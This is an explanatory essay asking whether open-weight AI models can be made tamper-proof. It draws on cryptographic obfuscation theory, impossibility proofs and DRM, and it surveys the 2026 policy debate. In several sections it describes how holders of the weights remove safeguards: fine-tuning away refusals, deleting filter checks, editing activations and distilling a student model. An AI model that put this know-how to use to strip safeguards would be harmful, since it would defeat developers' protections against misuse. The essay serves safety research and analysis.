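# Program obfuscation and digital rights management as precedents for tamper-proof released models

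## What would it mean for a released model to be tamper-proof?

Program obfuscation rewrites a program so that it still does its job but is harder to understand or alter. Digital rights management (DRM), or copy protection, uses technical measures to limit what the buyer of a recording or program can do with it. Both arose because suppliers wanted to keep some control over a working product after handing it to people they did not trust. Developers of AI models face the same problem when they publish a model for anyone to download. Most build in some protection against harmful use, but anyone who has the model can try to remove that protection. A released model would be tamper-proof if nobody could remove it, or if removing it took more effort than it was worth.

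### What a holder of the weights can do

A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that computes with them. Training sets the weights, at great expense, and they hold whatever the model has learned. An open-weight release publishes the weights for anyone to download. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes this from open-source release, because developers often withhold the training data and much of the code. Without these, a user cannot rebuild the model from scratch, but can still run it, copy it and train it further.

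A safeguard is anything built into a model to stop it from giving harmful help. The most common one is training the model to refuse certain requests. Developers also place filters around a model to screen its inputs and outputs.

How well a safeguard holds depends on the access an attacker has. Black-box access is the ability to send inputs and see outputs, which is all an online chatbot's user gets. White-box access is the ability to read, run and change every part of the model, and an open-weight release gives it to everyone. An attacker with black-box access has to search for a wording that gets past the safeguard (a jailbreak). White-box access adds much stronger methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists training the model further for a harmful purpose, deleting the code that blocks harmful uses, and undoing the earlier safety training. Further training of an existing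 model, usually on little data, is called fine-tuning. An attacker can also leave the weights alone and alter the intermediate values the network computes as it runs. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) counts both fine-tuning and altering these values as tampering.

A developer also cannot correct a mistake after releasing a model's weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, outside evaluators found that an update of GPT-4o was excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because it has no control over the copies people already have.

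### A definition, and three grades of security

Let *M* be the model as its developer wants it to behave, refusals included. Behaviour-preserving protection is a procedure that turns *M* into another model, *M′*, which the developer publishes instead. It has to meet three conditions:

- Same outputs: for every input *x*, *M′*(*x*) equals *M*(*x*), or differs from it by no more than a small tolerance ε.
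- Bounded extra cost: running *M′* takes at most (1 + *c*) times the computation of running *M*, for some *c* that users will put up with.
- Security: a person who holds *M′*, and can read and edit all of it, cannot cheaply remove the safeguard.

Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, give a similar definition for a commercial purpose. The model owner wants to authorise every use, so the protected model gives good answers only to a user who supplies a valid permission. They bound the loss of quality and the extra computation much as above. Their security definition assumes an attacker with complete white-box access, who wins by building a stand-alone copy that works without permissions or by forging a permission. An attacker on a safeguard wants something slightly different, a model that keeps *M*'s abilities and gives the help that *M* refuses.

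Most of the difficulty is in the word "cheaply", which can carry at least three meanings.

On the strictest reading, an attacker can learn nothing from the file *M′* that he could not have learned by querying *M*. Cryptographers call this virtual black-box (VBB) obfuscation. Even this would only protect a released model as well as serving it online does. Jailbreaks work on served models too, and a company serving a model can at least monitor traffic and close accounts. The holder of *M′* can also query it as often as he likes and train a new model on the answers, which is called distillation. Cheng and colleagues prove that no scheme of their kind is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited queries. They also show that if *d* measures the complexity of the class of models, a number of answers proportional to (*d* + log(1/δ))/ε² is enough to copy the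 model to within an average squared error of ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Such a copy should also reproduce the model's refusals, so distillation threatens the developer's investment more directly than it threatens the safeguard.

A weaker condition is that removing the safeguard must cost at least a stated fraction, ρ, of what it would cost to train *M* from scratch. Cheng and colleagues take ρ = 1 as their ideal. No protection can do better, since an attacker who can pay for a whole training run doesn't need *M′*. This condition is attractive because it lets a developer state a security claim as a sum of money. If a model cost $100 million to train and ρ were one tenth, removal would cost at least $10 million, which would stop a lone criminal but probably not a state.

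The weakest condition is that removing a safeguard takes longer than it would on an unprotected copy, by an unspecified amount. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, describe the goal as changing the model once, before release, so that harmful fine-tuning needs as many steps as possible while normal performance stays the same. They leave out attackers who have the resources to distil the model or train one from scratch. They also distinguish accidental misuse, where some friction is useful, from determined attack, where it may help little. Casper and colleagues think that delay is all anyone can hope for, because enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard. Researchers do not yet agree on how to measure the delay. *TamperBench* (2026), which proposes a common set of tests, found that earlier studies differed in their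 attacks, metrics and assumptions about the attacker.

Even if a safeguard is slow or expensive to remove, only one person has to remove it, because that person can upload the altered model for everyone else to download. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models already exist in versions fine-tuned to disable their safeguards. The relevant measure is therefore how much time and money the most capable person willing to share the result would need, rather than what the average user would need.

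### The wrapper

The simplest way to protect a model is to put a check in front of it:

*M′*(*x*, *p*) = *M*(*x*) if the check on (*x*, *p*) passes, and nothing otherwise.

In the version Cheng and colleagues discuss, *p* is a digital signature. The user sends the owner a short code derived from the input *x*. An owner who approves signs the code with a secret key and returns the signature. The published program contains a public key that can verify signatures but not produce them. A safety version might drop *p* and use a filter that decides whether *x* is a harmful request.

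The wrapper meets the first two conditions very well. On approved inputs it gives exactly the same outputs as *M*, and verifying a signature takes almost no time compared with running a large model. It also holds up against a user with black-box access, who would have to forge a signature. A user with white-box access can instead open the program, find the line that checks whether *M* may run, and delete it, leaving only *M*. A longer key would not stop him, because he does not need to forge a signature, and he could remove a more sophisticated filter in the same way. For this reason Casper and colleagues call external filters trivial to disable once a user has the model.

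The wrapper fails because it contains *M* as a separate, working part. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a check must be so entangled with the model's computation that removing it would destroy what the model has learned.

Refusal training may act much like a wrapper around a model's abilities, even though the tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as everything else and there is no separate line of code to delete. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 study by Jain and others, who found that fine-tuning usually leaves a model's underlying abilities alone and learns a thin transformation on top of them. Jain's group also called this a "wrapper", and found that a little more fine-tuning could revive the ability underneath. This is consistent with O'Brien and colleagues' observation that safeguards added after the main training have struggled to survive more than a few dozen steps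 of hostile fine-tuning.

### Locked and absent capabilities

When a model refuses to explain something, the capability may be locked, meaning that it is present in the weights but blocked by a safeguard, or absent, meaning that the model never learned it. The two can be hard to distinguish from outside. Further training reveals the difference, because a locked capability needs only a little training to reappear, while an absent one has to be taught.

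*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tests tamper-resistance by fine-tuning a model on a small, fixed sample from the forbidden subject, about half a million tokens (word fragments), and measuring how much ability returns. The result is given as a compute ratio, the share of a normal training run that an ordinary model needs to do equally well in that subject. A score of 0.6 means that the model does as well as an ordinary one 60 per cent of the way through training. In experiments with models of 800 million parameters, the fine-tuning reversed most of the apparent effect of an "unlearning" method applied after training. Models that had never been trained on the material recovered much less. The test represents an attacker with limited resources, and Roland and colleagues expect that more data or computing power would partly restore the capability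 even in these models.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data from which they had removed texts on dual-use biology, so that the capability would be absent from the start. They then attacked the models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens. The models resisted more than ten times as long as those with the best safeguards added after training. On the scale of ρ, the attack was roughly 1/1,800 of the original training, which used 550 billion tokens, and it took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors. Overcoming the models' resistance may take much more compute, but the experiment only shows that they resist attacks up to this size.

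Filtering training data has limits too. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when testers put it in the prompt. Casper and colleagues think the evidence favours filtering for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for dispositions such as toxicity or the readiness to refuse.

Leaving a capability out of a model does not count as behaviour-preserving protection, because the result is a different model. Some knowledge needed to make vaccines also helps in making biological weapons, and a developer may want a model that has this knowledge and shares it carefully. Roland and colleagues train a shared core with detachable modules, one for each sensitive subject, and suggest that a developer could delete the modules before an open release. The published file would then contain little sensitive knowledge to unlock, but it would also be less useful to a vaccine researcher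 than the version the developer kept.

### Why obfuscation and copy protection are the precedents

With ordinary encryption, two people who trust each other keep a message from a third party, who never gets the key. With a released model, the recipient is the adversary. His own machine must carry out every step of the computation, and he can halt it at any point and read or change its memory.

The user of an obfuscated program is in the same position, since whatever the programmer wants to hide is in the code that the user's machine runs. The owner of a copy-protected disc is too, because the player has to decrypt the film to show it, so the owner must have the means of decryption. The supplier cannot withhold the secret in any of these cases, because the product would not work without it, and can only try to deliver it in a form that the customer can use but not extract.

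Research on obfuscation provides exact definitions, built on the same three conditions as above, and theorems about which of those conditions can be met. Copy protection adds decades of experience with attackers who had the product at home and plenty of time. Neither carries over to neural networks automatically. Cheng and colleagues prove that a strong form of obfuscation would give the protection they want, if it exists for the models in question. But they also point out that practical software obfuscation relies on separate execution paths and tangled control flow, and a neural network has little of either. Its computation is smooth, so a small change to a weight makes a small change in the output, and anyone with the file can calculate the direction of that change, which is what fine-tuning depends on.

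### The dispute of 2026

The answer matters to a policy argument that intensified in July 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces it to the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones, while the US administration was weighing action against open models. An industry letter dated 24 July, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 initial signatories, including Meta and Microsoft; Google and OpenAI signed soon after. The letter concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" but opposes prohibition, arguing that defenders need comparable models and that outside researchers can find flaws and develop safeguards. Anthropic did not sign. Amodei replied that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities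 are a public good. He doubted that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, called guardrails very difficult to apply to them, and asked for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Neither side claims that a safeguard in published weights will hold. If such a safeguard could hold, testers could judge a model as its developer ships it. For now, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that a worst-case assessment has to cover what the model can do after malicious fine-tuning. On that basis, a developer whose model has a dangerous capability in its weights has to remove the capability, keep the model closed, or accept that strangers will be able to use it.

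## What did the proof that perfect obfuscation is impossible show?

Cryptographers had reasons to hope for a general method of virtual black-box obfuscation, which would make a program's code reveal no more than running it on chosen inputs would. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman suggested that a "one-way compiler" might turn a readable program into machine code that nobody could decipher. Programs are also hard to analyse in general (no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever stop), so it seemed plausible that a scrambled program would be useful only for running. A general obfuscator would also have had commercial value. For example, a mathematician who found a fast way to factor large numbers could have sold programs that used the method without revealing it.

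*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001, journal version 2012), by Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, proved that no general method of perfect obfuscation exists. The paper constructed programs whose code reveals more than queries do, no matter how anyone rewrites it.

### The definition

An obfuscator *O* takes a program *P* and returns a new program *O*(*P*). It has to meet three conditions, similar to those for behaviour-preserving protection of a model:

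- Functionality: *O*(*P*) computes the same function as *P*.
- Polynomial slowdown: if *P* has size *n*, then *O*(*P*) has size at most *p*(*n*) for some fixed polynomial *p*, with a similar limit on running time. This is a generous allowance, since *n*³ would qualify.
- Virtual black-box property: for every efficient algorithm *A* there is an efficient algorithm *S* and a negligible function *ν* such that, for every program *P* of size *n*,

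| Pr[*A*(*O*(*P*)) = 1] − Pr[*S*ᴾ(1ⁿ) = 1] | ≤ *ν*(*n*).

*A* is the adversary. It receives the obfuscated code and answers a yes-or-no question about the program, with 1 for yes. *S* is the simulator, which must do as well without the code. The superscript *P* means that *S* can send inputs to *P* and see the outputs. *S* also receives 1ⁿ, a string of *n* ones, where *n* is the size of the program. Both algorithms may make random choices. "Efficient" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some polynomial in *n*.

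The formula requires *S* to answer yes almost exactly as often as *A* does. "Almost" means that the gap is negligible, so as *n* grows, it eventually falls below the inverse of every polynomial in *n*, including 1/*n*, 1/*n*² and 1/*n*¹⁰⁰. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, but 1/*n*⁵ is not. An attacker cannot make up for a negligible advantage by repeating the attack any feasible number of times.

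The definition limits *A* to one bit, though a real attacker would want more. If *A* could output anything, the definition would fail, because *A* could output the obfuscated program itself and *S* could not produce a working copy of any function that is hard to learn from queries. Barak and colleagues therefore chose the weakest version of the requirement they could, because ruling it out rules out all the stronger ones.

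### The proof for two programs

The proof relies on the difference between having a program and only being able to query it. A program is a short description of a function, and someone who has the program can give it to another program as input, while someone who can only send queries doesn't have that description.

Choose two secrets, α and β, each a random string of *k* bits, and define two programs:

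- *C*(*x*) = β if *x* = α, and a string of *k* zeros otherwise.
- *D*(*P*) = 1 if *P*(α) = β, and 0 otherwise.

*C* works like a password check that returns a second secret when the password is right. *D* takes another program as its input, runs it on α and checks whether the result is β. (*D* stops after a fixed number of steps, in case the program it is testing never finishes.)

An attacker who has obfuscated copies of both programs can run the copy of *D* with the copy of *C* as its input. The obfuscated *C* still maps α to β, so the output is 1. The attacker gets this result without understanding either program or learning α or β.

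If the attacker replaces *C* with a program *Z* that outputs zeros on every input and does the same thing, the output is 0 unless β is all zeros, which has probability 2⁻ᵏ. He can therefore distinguish *C* from *Z* almost without error.

A person limited to queries can hardly distinguish them. *C* and *Z* differ only on the input α, which he has to guess. If *k* is 128 and he makes 2⁶⁰ guesses (about a billion billion), his chance of success is about 2⁻⁶⁸, or one in 300 billion billion. Querying *D* does not help much either, because *D* outputs 1 only if he submits a program that maps α to β, and a program written without knowledge of either secret will almost never do that.

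The adversary *A* answers yes with probability 1 when it has *C* and with probability 2⁻ᵏ when it has *Z*. Any simulator *S* must answer yes about equally often in both cases, so it cannot match *A* in both, which contradicts the definition. The argument applies to any obfuscator, however it works, as long as the obfuscated programs still compute the right functions and run in reasonable time.

### From two programs to one

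The definition concerns a single program, so Barak and colleagues combine *C* and *D* into one program *F* with an extra input bit as a switch:

*F*(0, *x*) = *C*(*x*) and *F*(1, *x*) = *D*(*x*).

An attacker who has *O*(*F*) fixes the switch at 0 to get a working copy of *C*, fixes it at 1 to get a working copy of *D*, and runs the copy of *D* on the copy of *C*. Querying *F* gives the same information as querying *C* and *D* separately, so the rest of the argument still holds. This proves the theorem for programs that accept inputs of any length (formally, Turing machines) without any unproven assumption.

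The proof is harder for circuits, which are fixed networks of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of inputs. The attacker's copies of *C* and *D* are equally large, because each is the whole of *O*(*F*) with one bit fixed. A circuit's description is longer than the input the circuit accepts, so the copy of *C* is too long to be an input to the copy of *D*.

An encryption scheme solves this problem by letting the attacker feed in *C* one gate at a time. The new version of *D* contains a hidden key and performs three functions:

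1. It returns α, encrypted bit by bit.
2. Given two encrypted bits and a logical operation such as AND, it decrypts the bits, applies the operation and returns the result in encrypted form.
3. Given *k* encrypted bits, it decrypts them and, if they spell out β, returns α.

An attacker with the code can see the gates of his copy of *C*. He asks for the encrypted bits of α and uses function 2 to work through the gates in order, which gives him an encryption of *C*(α). He passes this to function 3, which returns α because *C*(α) is β. He then runs his copy on α, and a nonzero result shows that it is *C* and not *Z*. *D* handles only a few encrypted bits at a time, so the size of *C* doesn't matter.

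Someone limited to queries has no gates to work through. He can run his own circuits on the encrypted α, but he does not know β and has almost no chance of producing an encryption of it. Barak and colleagues show that standard private-key encryption of a suitable strength remains secure even against a person who can use function 2, so the encrypted bits reveal nothing about α. Such encryption exists if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Most of cryptography depends on this assumption, although nobody has proved it.

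For obfuscators that run efficiently, the theorem holds even without assuming that one-way functions exist. Suppose an efficient obfuscator is applied to a program that outputs a secret bit on one secret input and zero on all others. Anyone who could recover the original program from the obfuscated one would learn the secret bit, which the virtual black-box property forbids. Obfuscating such programs would therefore be a one-way function. So if efficient obfuscators existed, one-way functions would exist, and by the theorem obfuscators would then be impossible, which is a contradiction.

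Barak and colleagues then strengthen the construction by adding a third part, which outputs the full description of *D* and a further random string to anyone who enters α. Given any program that computes the same function, an attacker can rebuild all of the original source code in time roughly proportional to the square of that program's running time. A person with only black-box access cannot distinguish one particular bit of the source from a coin toss. A better obfuscator would not prevent the reconstruction, because the weakness is in the function itself.

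### How far the result extends

If one-way functions exist, the result rules out even obfuscators with unlimited computing time, because the attack works on every equivalent program. It also rules out obfuscators that only have to hide a single bit, or that only have to work for a small but non-negligible share of the programs in the family.

Barak and colleagues also consider an obfuscator that may make mistakes but gets each input right with probability at least 1 − ε over its own random choices. The attack described above can fail here, because the attacker's queries to *D* depend on how the gates of *C* are connected, and the obfuscator could place its errors on exactly those queries. They fix this by altering *D* so that the attacker can replace each encrypted bit with a fresh encryption of the same bit before using it. Each query then depends on the wiring only through two bits and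 one of 16 logical operations, which makes 64 combinations. The chance of a wrong answer to any one of these queries is at most 64ε, and the attacker recovers the source with probability at least 1 − ε·*p*(*k*) for some fixed polynomial *p*. This extension also needs one-way functions.

The 2012 version does not rule out one kind of approximate obfuscation, in which the obfuscated program has to match the original only on most inputs drawn from some distribution, such as the uniform one. That would be enough for some purposes, but not for others, such as checking digital signatures. Almost all strings are invalid signatures, so a program that rejects every signature agrees with a genuine checker on almost all inputs.

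Restricting obfuscation to very simple programs does not avoid the problem either. The class TC0 consists of moderately sized circuits whose depth stays constant however long the input is. They are built from threshold gates, which output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1. Barak and colleagues show that TC0 contains programs that no one can obfuscate, if certain products of two large primes are hard to factor. Moni Naor and Omer Reingold had already shown that, on this assumption, TC0 circuits can compute pseudorandom functions, whose outputs no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. The counterexample uses such functions, and its other parts add little depth. A threshold gate is also the simplest model of an artificial neuron, which is one reason to ask whether the theorem applies to language models.

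The proof also rules out general methods for some intended uses of obfuscation. If secure signature schemes exist, at least one of them lets anyone extract the secret key from any program that signs. The same is true of private-key encryption. Diffie and Hellman's idea of turning private-key schemes into public-key ones by scrambling the encryption program therefore cannot work safely for every scheme. Copy protection uses software watermarking to mark each customer's copy so that leaks can be traced. If one-way functions exist, no watermarking scheme can give every program a mark that leaves its behaviour unchanged and that nobody can remove, because for some programs the customer can reconstruct the unmarked source.

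A later paper, *Impossibility of Quantum Virtual Black-Box Obfuscation of Classical Circuits* (2020), proves that general virtual black-box obfuscation of ordinary circuits is still impossible when the obfuscated program is stored as a quantum state. This had been another possible way around the earlier result, because measuring a quantum state does not reveal everything about it, so the program might have been usable without being readable.

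The main objection is that nobody would want to run *C* and *D*. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample somewhat contrived, and they say the theorem leaves room for making programs unintelligible in some weaker but still precise sense. The theorem shows that no obfuscator works for every program, so it might still be possible to protect a particular useful program.

### Attackers with other information

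Goldwasser and Kalai (2005), in *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input*, tried to extend the impossibility result to more natural programs. Because an attacker usually knows something besides the obfuscated code, they changed the definition to give both the adversary and the simulator some additional information *z*. The simulator must still do as well as the adversary.

Goldwasser and Kalai give the example of an employer, Alice, who wants her assistant Bob to be able to decrypt only her messages about travel. She gives him an obfuscated program that contains her secret key and shows a message only if its subject line is "travel". A month later she gives him another for messages about recruitment. Each program may be safe alone, but Bob now has two that contain the same key. For either program, the other is auxiliary information that depends on the secret. Goldwasser and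 Kalai also consider independent information, which is fixed before anyone chooses the secret program.

The proof for independent information shows, without any unproven assumption, that a class of "filter" programs cannot be obfuscated. A filter program computes a cryptographic function, such as a signature, but only for a user who solves a puzzle attached to the input. The puzzles must come from an NP-complete problem, which means roughly that they are as hard as any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check.

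The result for dependent information is that at least one of two classes of programs cannot be obfuscated. The first class consists of programs with high pseudo-entropy, whose outputs on some list of inputs look too random to compress. It includes all pseudorandom functions, as well as secure encryption and signature programs that generate their random choices in the usual pseudorandom way. The second class consists of programs that release one secret bit to anyone who solves a given public puzzle.

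To see why, suppose that the puzzle programs can be obfuscated, and let *E* be an encryption program. Let the auxiliary information be an obfuscated puzzle program that releases its bit to anyone who submits a short program that gives the same output as *E* on every input in a fixed, long list. A person who has *O*(*E*) can submit it and get the bit. A person limited to queries can collect every output on the list, but cannot compress them into a program short enough to qualify. Having the obfuscated code therefore lets a person learn something that they could not learn from queries.

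Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues (2014) showed in *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator* which of the two alternatives holds if indistinguishability obfuscation, a weaker kind that Barak's group had also defined, exists. In that case, no family of programs with high pseudo-entropy has virtual black-box obfuscation against attackers with auxiliary information, even if that information is independent of the program. They also showed that security against such attackers is equivalent to having a single simulator that works for every attacker, given the attacker's code. The 2001 definition requires only that some simulator exist for each attacker, not that there be a way to find it.

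These results cover programs that people use every day, so much of the complaint about contrived examples does not apply to them. But the auxiliary information in the proofs is itself contrived. An attacker who obtains an obfuscated encryption program will not normally also have a puzzle program built to reward him for having it. The theorems rule out a guarantee that holds whatever else the attacker knows, but they do not provide a way to extract the key from an ordinary encryption program using the information an attacker would normally have.

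### Programs that can be obfuscated

If someone can work out a function completely from queries, obfuscating it is trivial, because the code can't reveal anything more about the function. The more interesting successes are in obfuscating programs about which queries reveal almost nothing.

The simplest example is a password check, or point function, which accepts one secret string and rejects everything else. Obfuscating it means publishing a checker that anyone can run and read without finding the password in it. Ran Canetti in 1997 and Hoeteck Wee in 2005 showed how to do this. Canetti's construction relies on a strong version of the Diffie–Hellman assumption, which is that certain problems about powers in a finite group are hard to solve. Goldwasser and Kalai note that these constructions meet a slightly weaker definition, in which the gap between adversary and simulator can be made smaller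 than any chosen inverse polynomial but need not be negligible. They also prove that any obfuscator for point functions stays secure when the attacker has independent auxiliary information. Obfuscation cannot protect a short password, because even an attacker with only black-box access can try every possibility.

Wichs and Zirdelis (2017), in *Obfuscating Compute-and-Compare Programs under LWE*, extended this to a much larger class. A compute-and-compare program contains a function *f* and a target *y*:

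CC[*f*, *y*](*x*) = 1 if *f*(*x*) = *y*, and 0 otherwise.

If *f* returns its input unchanged, this is a password check. But *f* can be any efficient computation. If *f* is decryption, for example, the program checks whether an encrypted message decrypts to a secret text. Another version outputs a stored message *z* when the comparison succeeds.

The security proof relies on the learning-with-errors (LWE) assumption that a large system of linear equations is hard to solve when its answers contain small random errors. Cryptographers have studied this assumption closely and regard it as standard. The basic construction turns *f* into a sequence of steps. Each step reads one input bit and has two large matrices, one for each value of that bit. The user multiplies the matrices that match the input. The product depends on *f*(*x*) but looks random, and the full program lets the user recognise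 the result only when *f*(*x*) equals *y*.

The obfuscated program is guaranteed to hide everything about *f* and *y*, provided that *y* remains unpredictable to someone who knows *f* and any available auxiliary information. Both programs in the two-program impossibility proof have the compute-and-compare form, if *D* accepts only programs up to a fixed length. *C* compares its input with α and releases β if they match. *D* runs its input on α and compares the result with β. Each can be obfuscated alone, because α and β are independent random strings. Together they fail the condition, because someone who knows α can run *C* on it and get β. Programs that are safe separately may be unsafe together, which was also the risk in giving Bob two decryption programs.

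All these programs are "evasive", meaning that on any input chosen in advance they almost certainly output zero. The University of Toronto's *Lecture 9* explains that this makes the simulator's task easier, because it can imitate black-box access by answering every query with zero, without any access to the program. Evasiveness alone does not guarantee that a program can be obfuscated. *C* and *D* combined with a switch are also evasive, and Wichs and Zirdelis cite a proof that no obfuscator can handle every evasive program when the attacker has auxiliary information. Their method works because it also requires *y* to stay unpredictable.

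As Wichs and Zirdelis explain, an evasive program has two kinds of user. Someone who knows enough about *y* can find an input that the program accepts, and secrecy is no longer guaranteed against that person. The program is secure against everyone else, but it outputs only zero for them. A supplier could use the message-releasing version to distribute an encrypted file, with the decryption key as *z*. People without the password would learn nothing about the key, but the first customer with the password would have the key and could pass it on. The developer of an open-weight model cannot divide users in this way, because the model has to give useful answers to everyone who downloads it, including people who want to remove its safeguards.

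## Does the impossibility proof apply to a language model?

Barak and colleagues proved that some programs are impossible to obfuscate, but their theorem leaves open whether a language model is one of them. A model's architecture fixes the form of its computation, but the same architecture can compute a huge range of functions depending on its weights. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some settings of the weights give a model that nobody can obfuscate, though nobody has shown that training ever produces such a model.

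### Weight settings that no one can obfuscate

Most current language models are transformers, networks that process all the tokens of a text in parallel through a fixed number of layers. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that a threshold circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can simulate a transformer on a text of *n* tokens if every intermediate value has at most *c* log *n* bits, for some constant *c*. Such transformers are therefore in the class TC0. Barak's group showed that this class contains unobfuscatable programs, assuming that certain numbers are hard to factor.

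The two results together do not yet imply that any transformer is unobfuscatable. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers can compute only functions in TC0, but in 2022 they left open whether transformers can compute all of them. The argument also needs a transformer that computes one of the unobfuscatable circuits.

Their paper comes close to providing one. They chose weights by hand to build a transformer with 2*d* layers that evaluates any threshold circuit of depth *d* described in its input. Suppose a developer published this transformer with a fixed opening prompt that describes an unobfuscatable circuit. The package would compute that circuit's function, one output bit at a time. No rewriting of the package could hide the circuit's secrets, but those secrets would be in the prompt rather than the weights.

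In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal answered the question they had left open, for a slightly idealised transformer. If the input is followed by enough blank tokens, transformers of fixed depth recognise exactly the problems in a uniform version of TC0, where one simple procedure generates the circuits for all input lengths. This does not quite complete the argument, because a single set of weights serves inputs of every length, while the secrets α and β in the impossibility proof have to grow with the required security and would eventually not fit. A wider network would have room for them, but *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) notes that letting the width grow with the input makes the family of transformers non-uniform to some degree.

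Step-by-step generation removes the difficulty. A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. Writing out intermediate steps this way before answering is called chain of thought. The 2022 theorem covers only a single pass through the network, not a model that reads its own output. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that with *T* such steps, a transformer of constant depth can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit with *T* gates can solve. Their transformers have separate trainable numbers for each position in the text, so the weights can hold a description of the whole circuit, including any secrets it contains.

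What a transformer can compute depends on how many steps it takes. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), a transformer that takes only about log *n* steps stays inside TC0, because a circuit can try every possible short chain in parallel and keep the consistent one. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a transformer that takes polynomially many steps can solve only problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. With no limit on the steps, transformers can simulate any Turing machine, according to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

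The impossibility theorem covers circuits in general, so it still applies to a model that goes beyond TC0. Barak's group considered TC0 only to find out whether simpler programs were safe. A model that reasons in steps can compute more of the unobfuscatable programs, and the argument then requires only one-way functions instead of the hardness of factoring.

Therefore, no procedure can give virtual black-box protection to every possible transformer. These results describe what happens as inputs and secrets grow, whereas a real model is one file of fixed size. This difference matters little if the question is only whether unprotectable weight settings exist, because a 128-bit secret is already too long to guess and a large model has billions of weights.

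### What training would have to produce

The proof uses programs designed to be unobfuscatable. Each must test code that a user supplies and output a secret if that code matches its own behaviour. The circuit version must do this on encrypted bits.

Language models have one of the features the proof needs, since they can follow a program that a user describes in the prompt. It would be strange for a model to learn the rest from ordinary text, though someone could add it deliberately. *Cryptography and AI*, by the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan, describes a network with an embedded circuit that checks digital signatures and changes the output when it finds a valid one. But a developer who wanted to protect a model would be very unlikely to add a mechanism that exposes it.

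This is a good reason to doubt that the theorem applies directly to trained models, but it does not show that anyone can obfuscate them. A security proof would have to cover a class of programs that includes trained models and excludes the counterexamples, and nobody has described such a class. The successes after 2001 depended on knowing the program's exact form, as with password checks and compute-and-compare programs. Goldwasser and Rothblum, in *On Best-Possible Obfuscation*, describe the positive results as covering very specific families of circuits. Nobody can describe what a trained model computes as precisely.

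Limiting the class to simpler programs doesn't look promising either. Barak and colleagues point out that their counterexample is about as complex as a pseudorandom function, so a class too simple to contain it would also exclude many programs that cryptographers need.

A developer could settle for an obfuscated model that matches the original on most inputs rather than all of them, a possibility the 2012 paper left open. Chatbot users would probably accept such a model. But a safeguard matters on only a small share of inputs, so a protected model could match the original on 99.9 per cent of ordinary prompts and still answer harmful ones.

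### Learning a model from its answers

Another argument against hiding weights applies whether or not trained models resemble the counterexamples. If people can relearn a model from its outputs, hiding the weights protects little. If they cannot, no general theorem shows that the model's code can be hidden.

A function that someone can learn completely from queries is trivial to obfuscate. If a language model were learnable in this way, its obfuscated version would be a distilled student, which the developer trains only on the model's answers and then publishes.

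The student would meet the virtual black-box definition even though anyone could fine-tune it, because an attacker limited to queries could have distilled the same student and fine-tuned that. The definition ignores the difference in cost between these two attacks, since it allows the simulator to take polynomially longer than the attacker. A developer, however, cares whether removing a safeguard costs $1,000 or $10 million.

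On the question of how learnable real models are, Vaikuntanathan reports that 2025 work by Golowich, Liu and Shetty, among others, found a surprising regularity in production language models. It appears in a table with a row for every possible opening of a text and a column for every possible continuation. Each entry is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to that continuation after that opening. Apart from a limited number of exceptions, the table is approximately low-rank, which means that a small set of rows is enough to reconstruct the others. In one example, a weighted sum of the rows for a few strings of unrelated words approximates the row for the beginning of a story about a boy who loved frogs.

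This suggests that someone could predict a model's response to one prompt from its responses to quite different ones. It makes copying look more feasible in principle, but it does not show what it would take to copy a large model to a useful standard. The predicted response would also be the one the model actually gives, which for a forbidden prompt would normally be a refusal.

A good copy of a model also need not be an exact one. In Vaikuntanathan's signature example, nobody without the signing key can find an input on which the altered network behaves unusually, so a student could match it on every prompt that anyone tries and still lack the hidden behaviour. Something similar should hold for an ability locked behind a refusal. If the ability never appears in the outputs, the student has nothing to learn it from.

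Both halves of the dilemma probably apply to most models. Everyday abilities appear in the outputs, so distillation can copy them, and hiding the weights only delays this. Locked abilities mostly do not appear in the outputs, so hiding the weights could do a lot to protect them, but no general theorem guarantees that the weights can be hidden.

Even so, distillation limits what any protection can achieve. An attacker can leave the refusals out of the student's training data, keep the general knowledge of chemistry or programming, and then teach the student whatever the refusals withheld. If *a* is the cost of generating the answers, *s* the cost of training the student, *t* the cost of teaching the missing part and *T* the cost of training the original model, then

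ρ ≤ (*a* + *s* + *t*) / *T*,

where ρ is the cost of removing the safeguard as a share of the original training cost. No protection that leaves the answers intact can do better than this.

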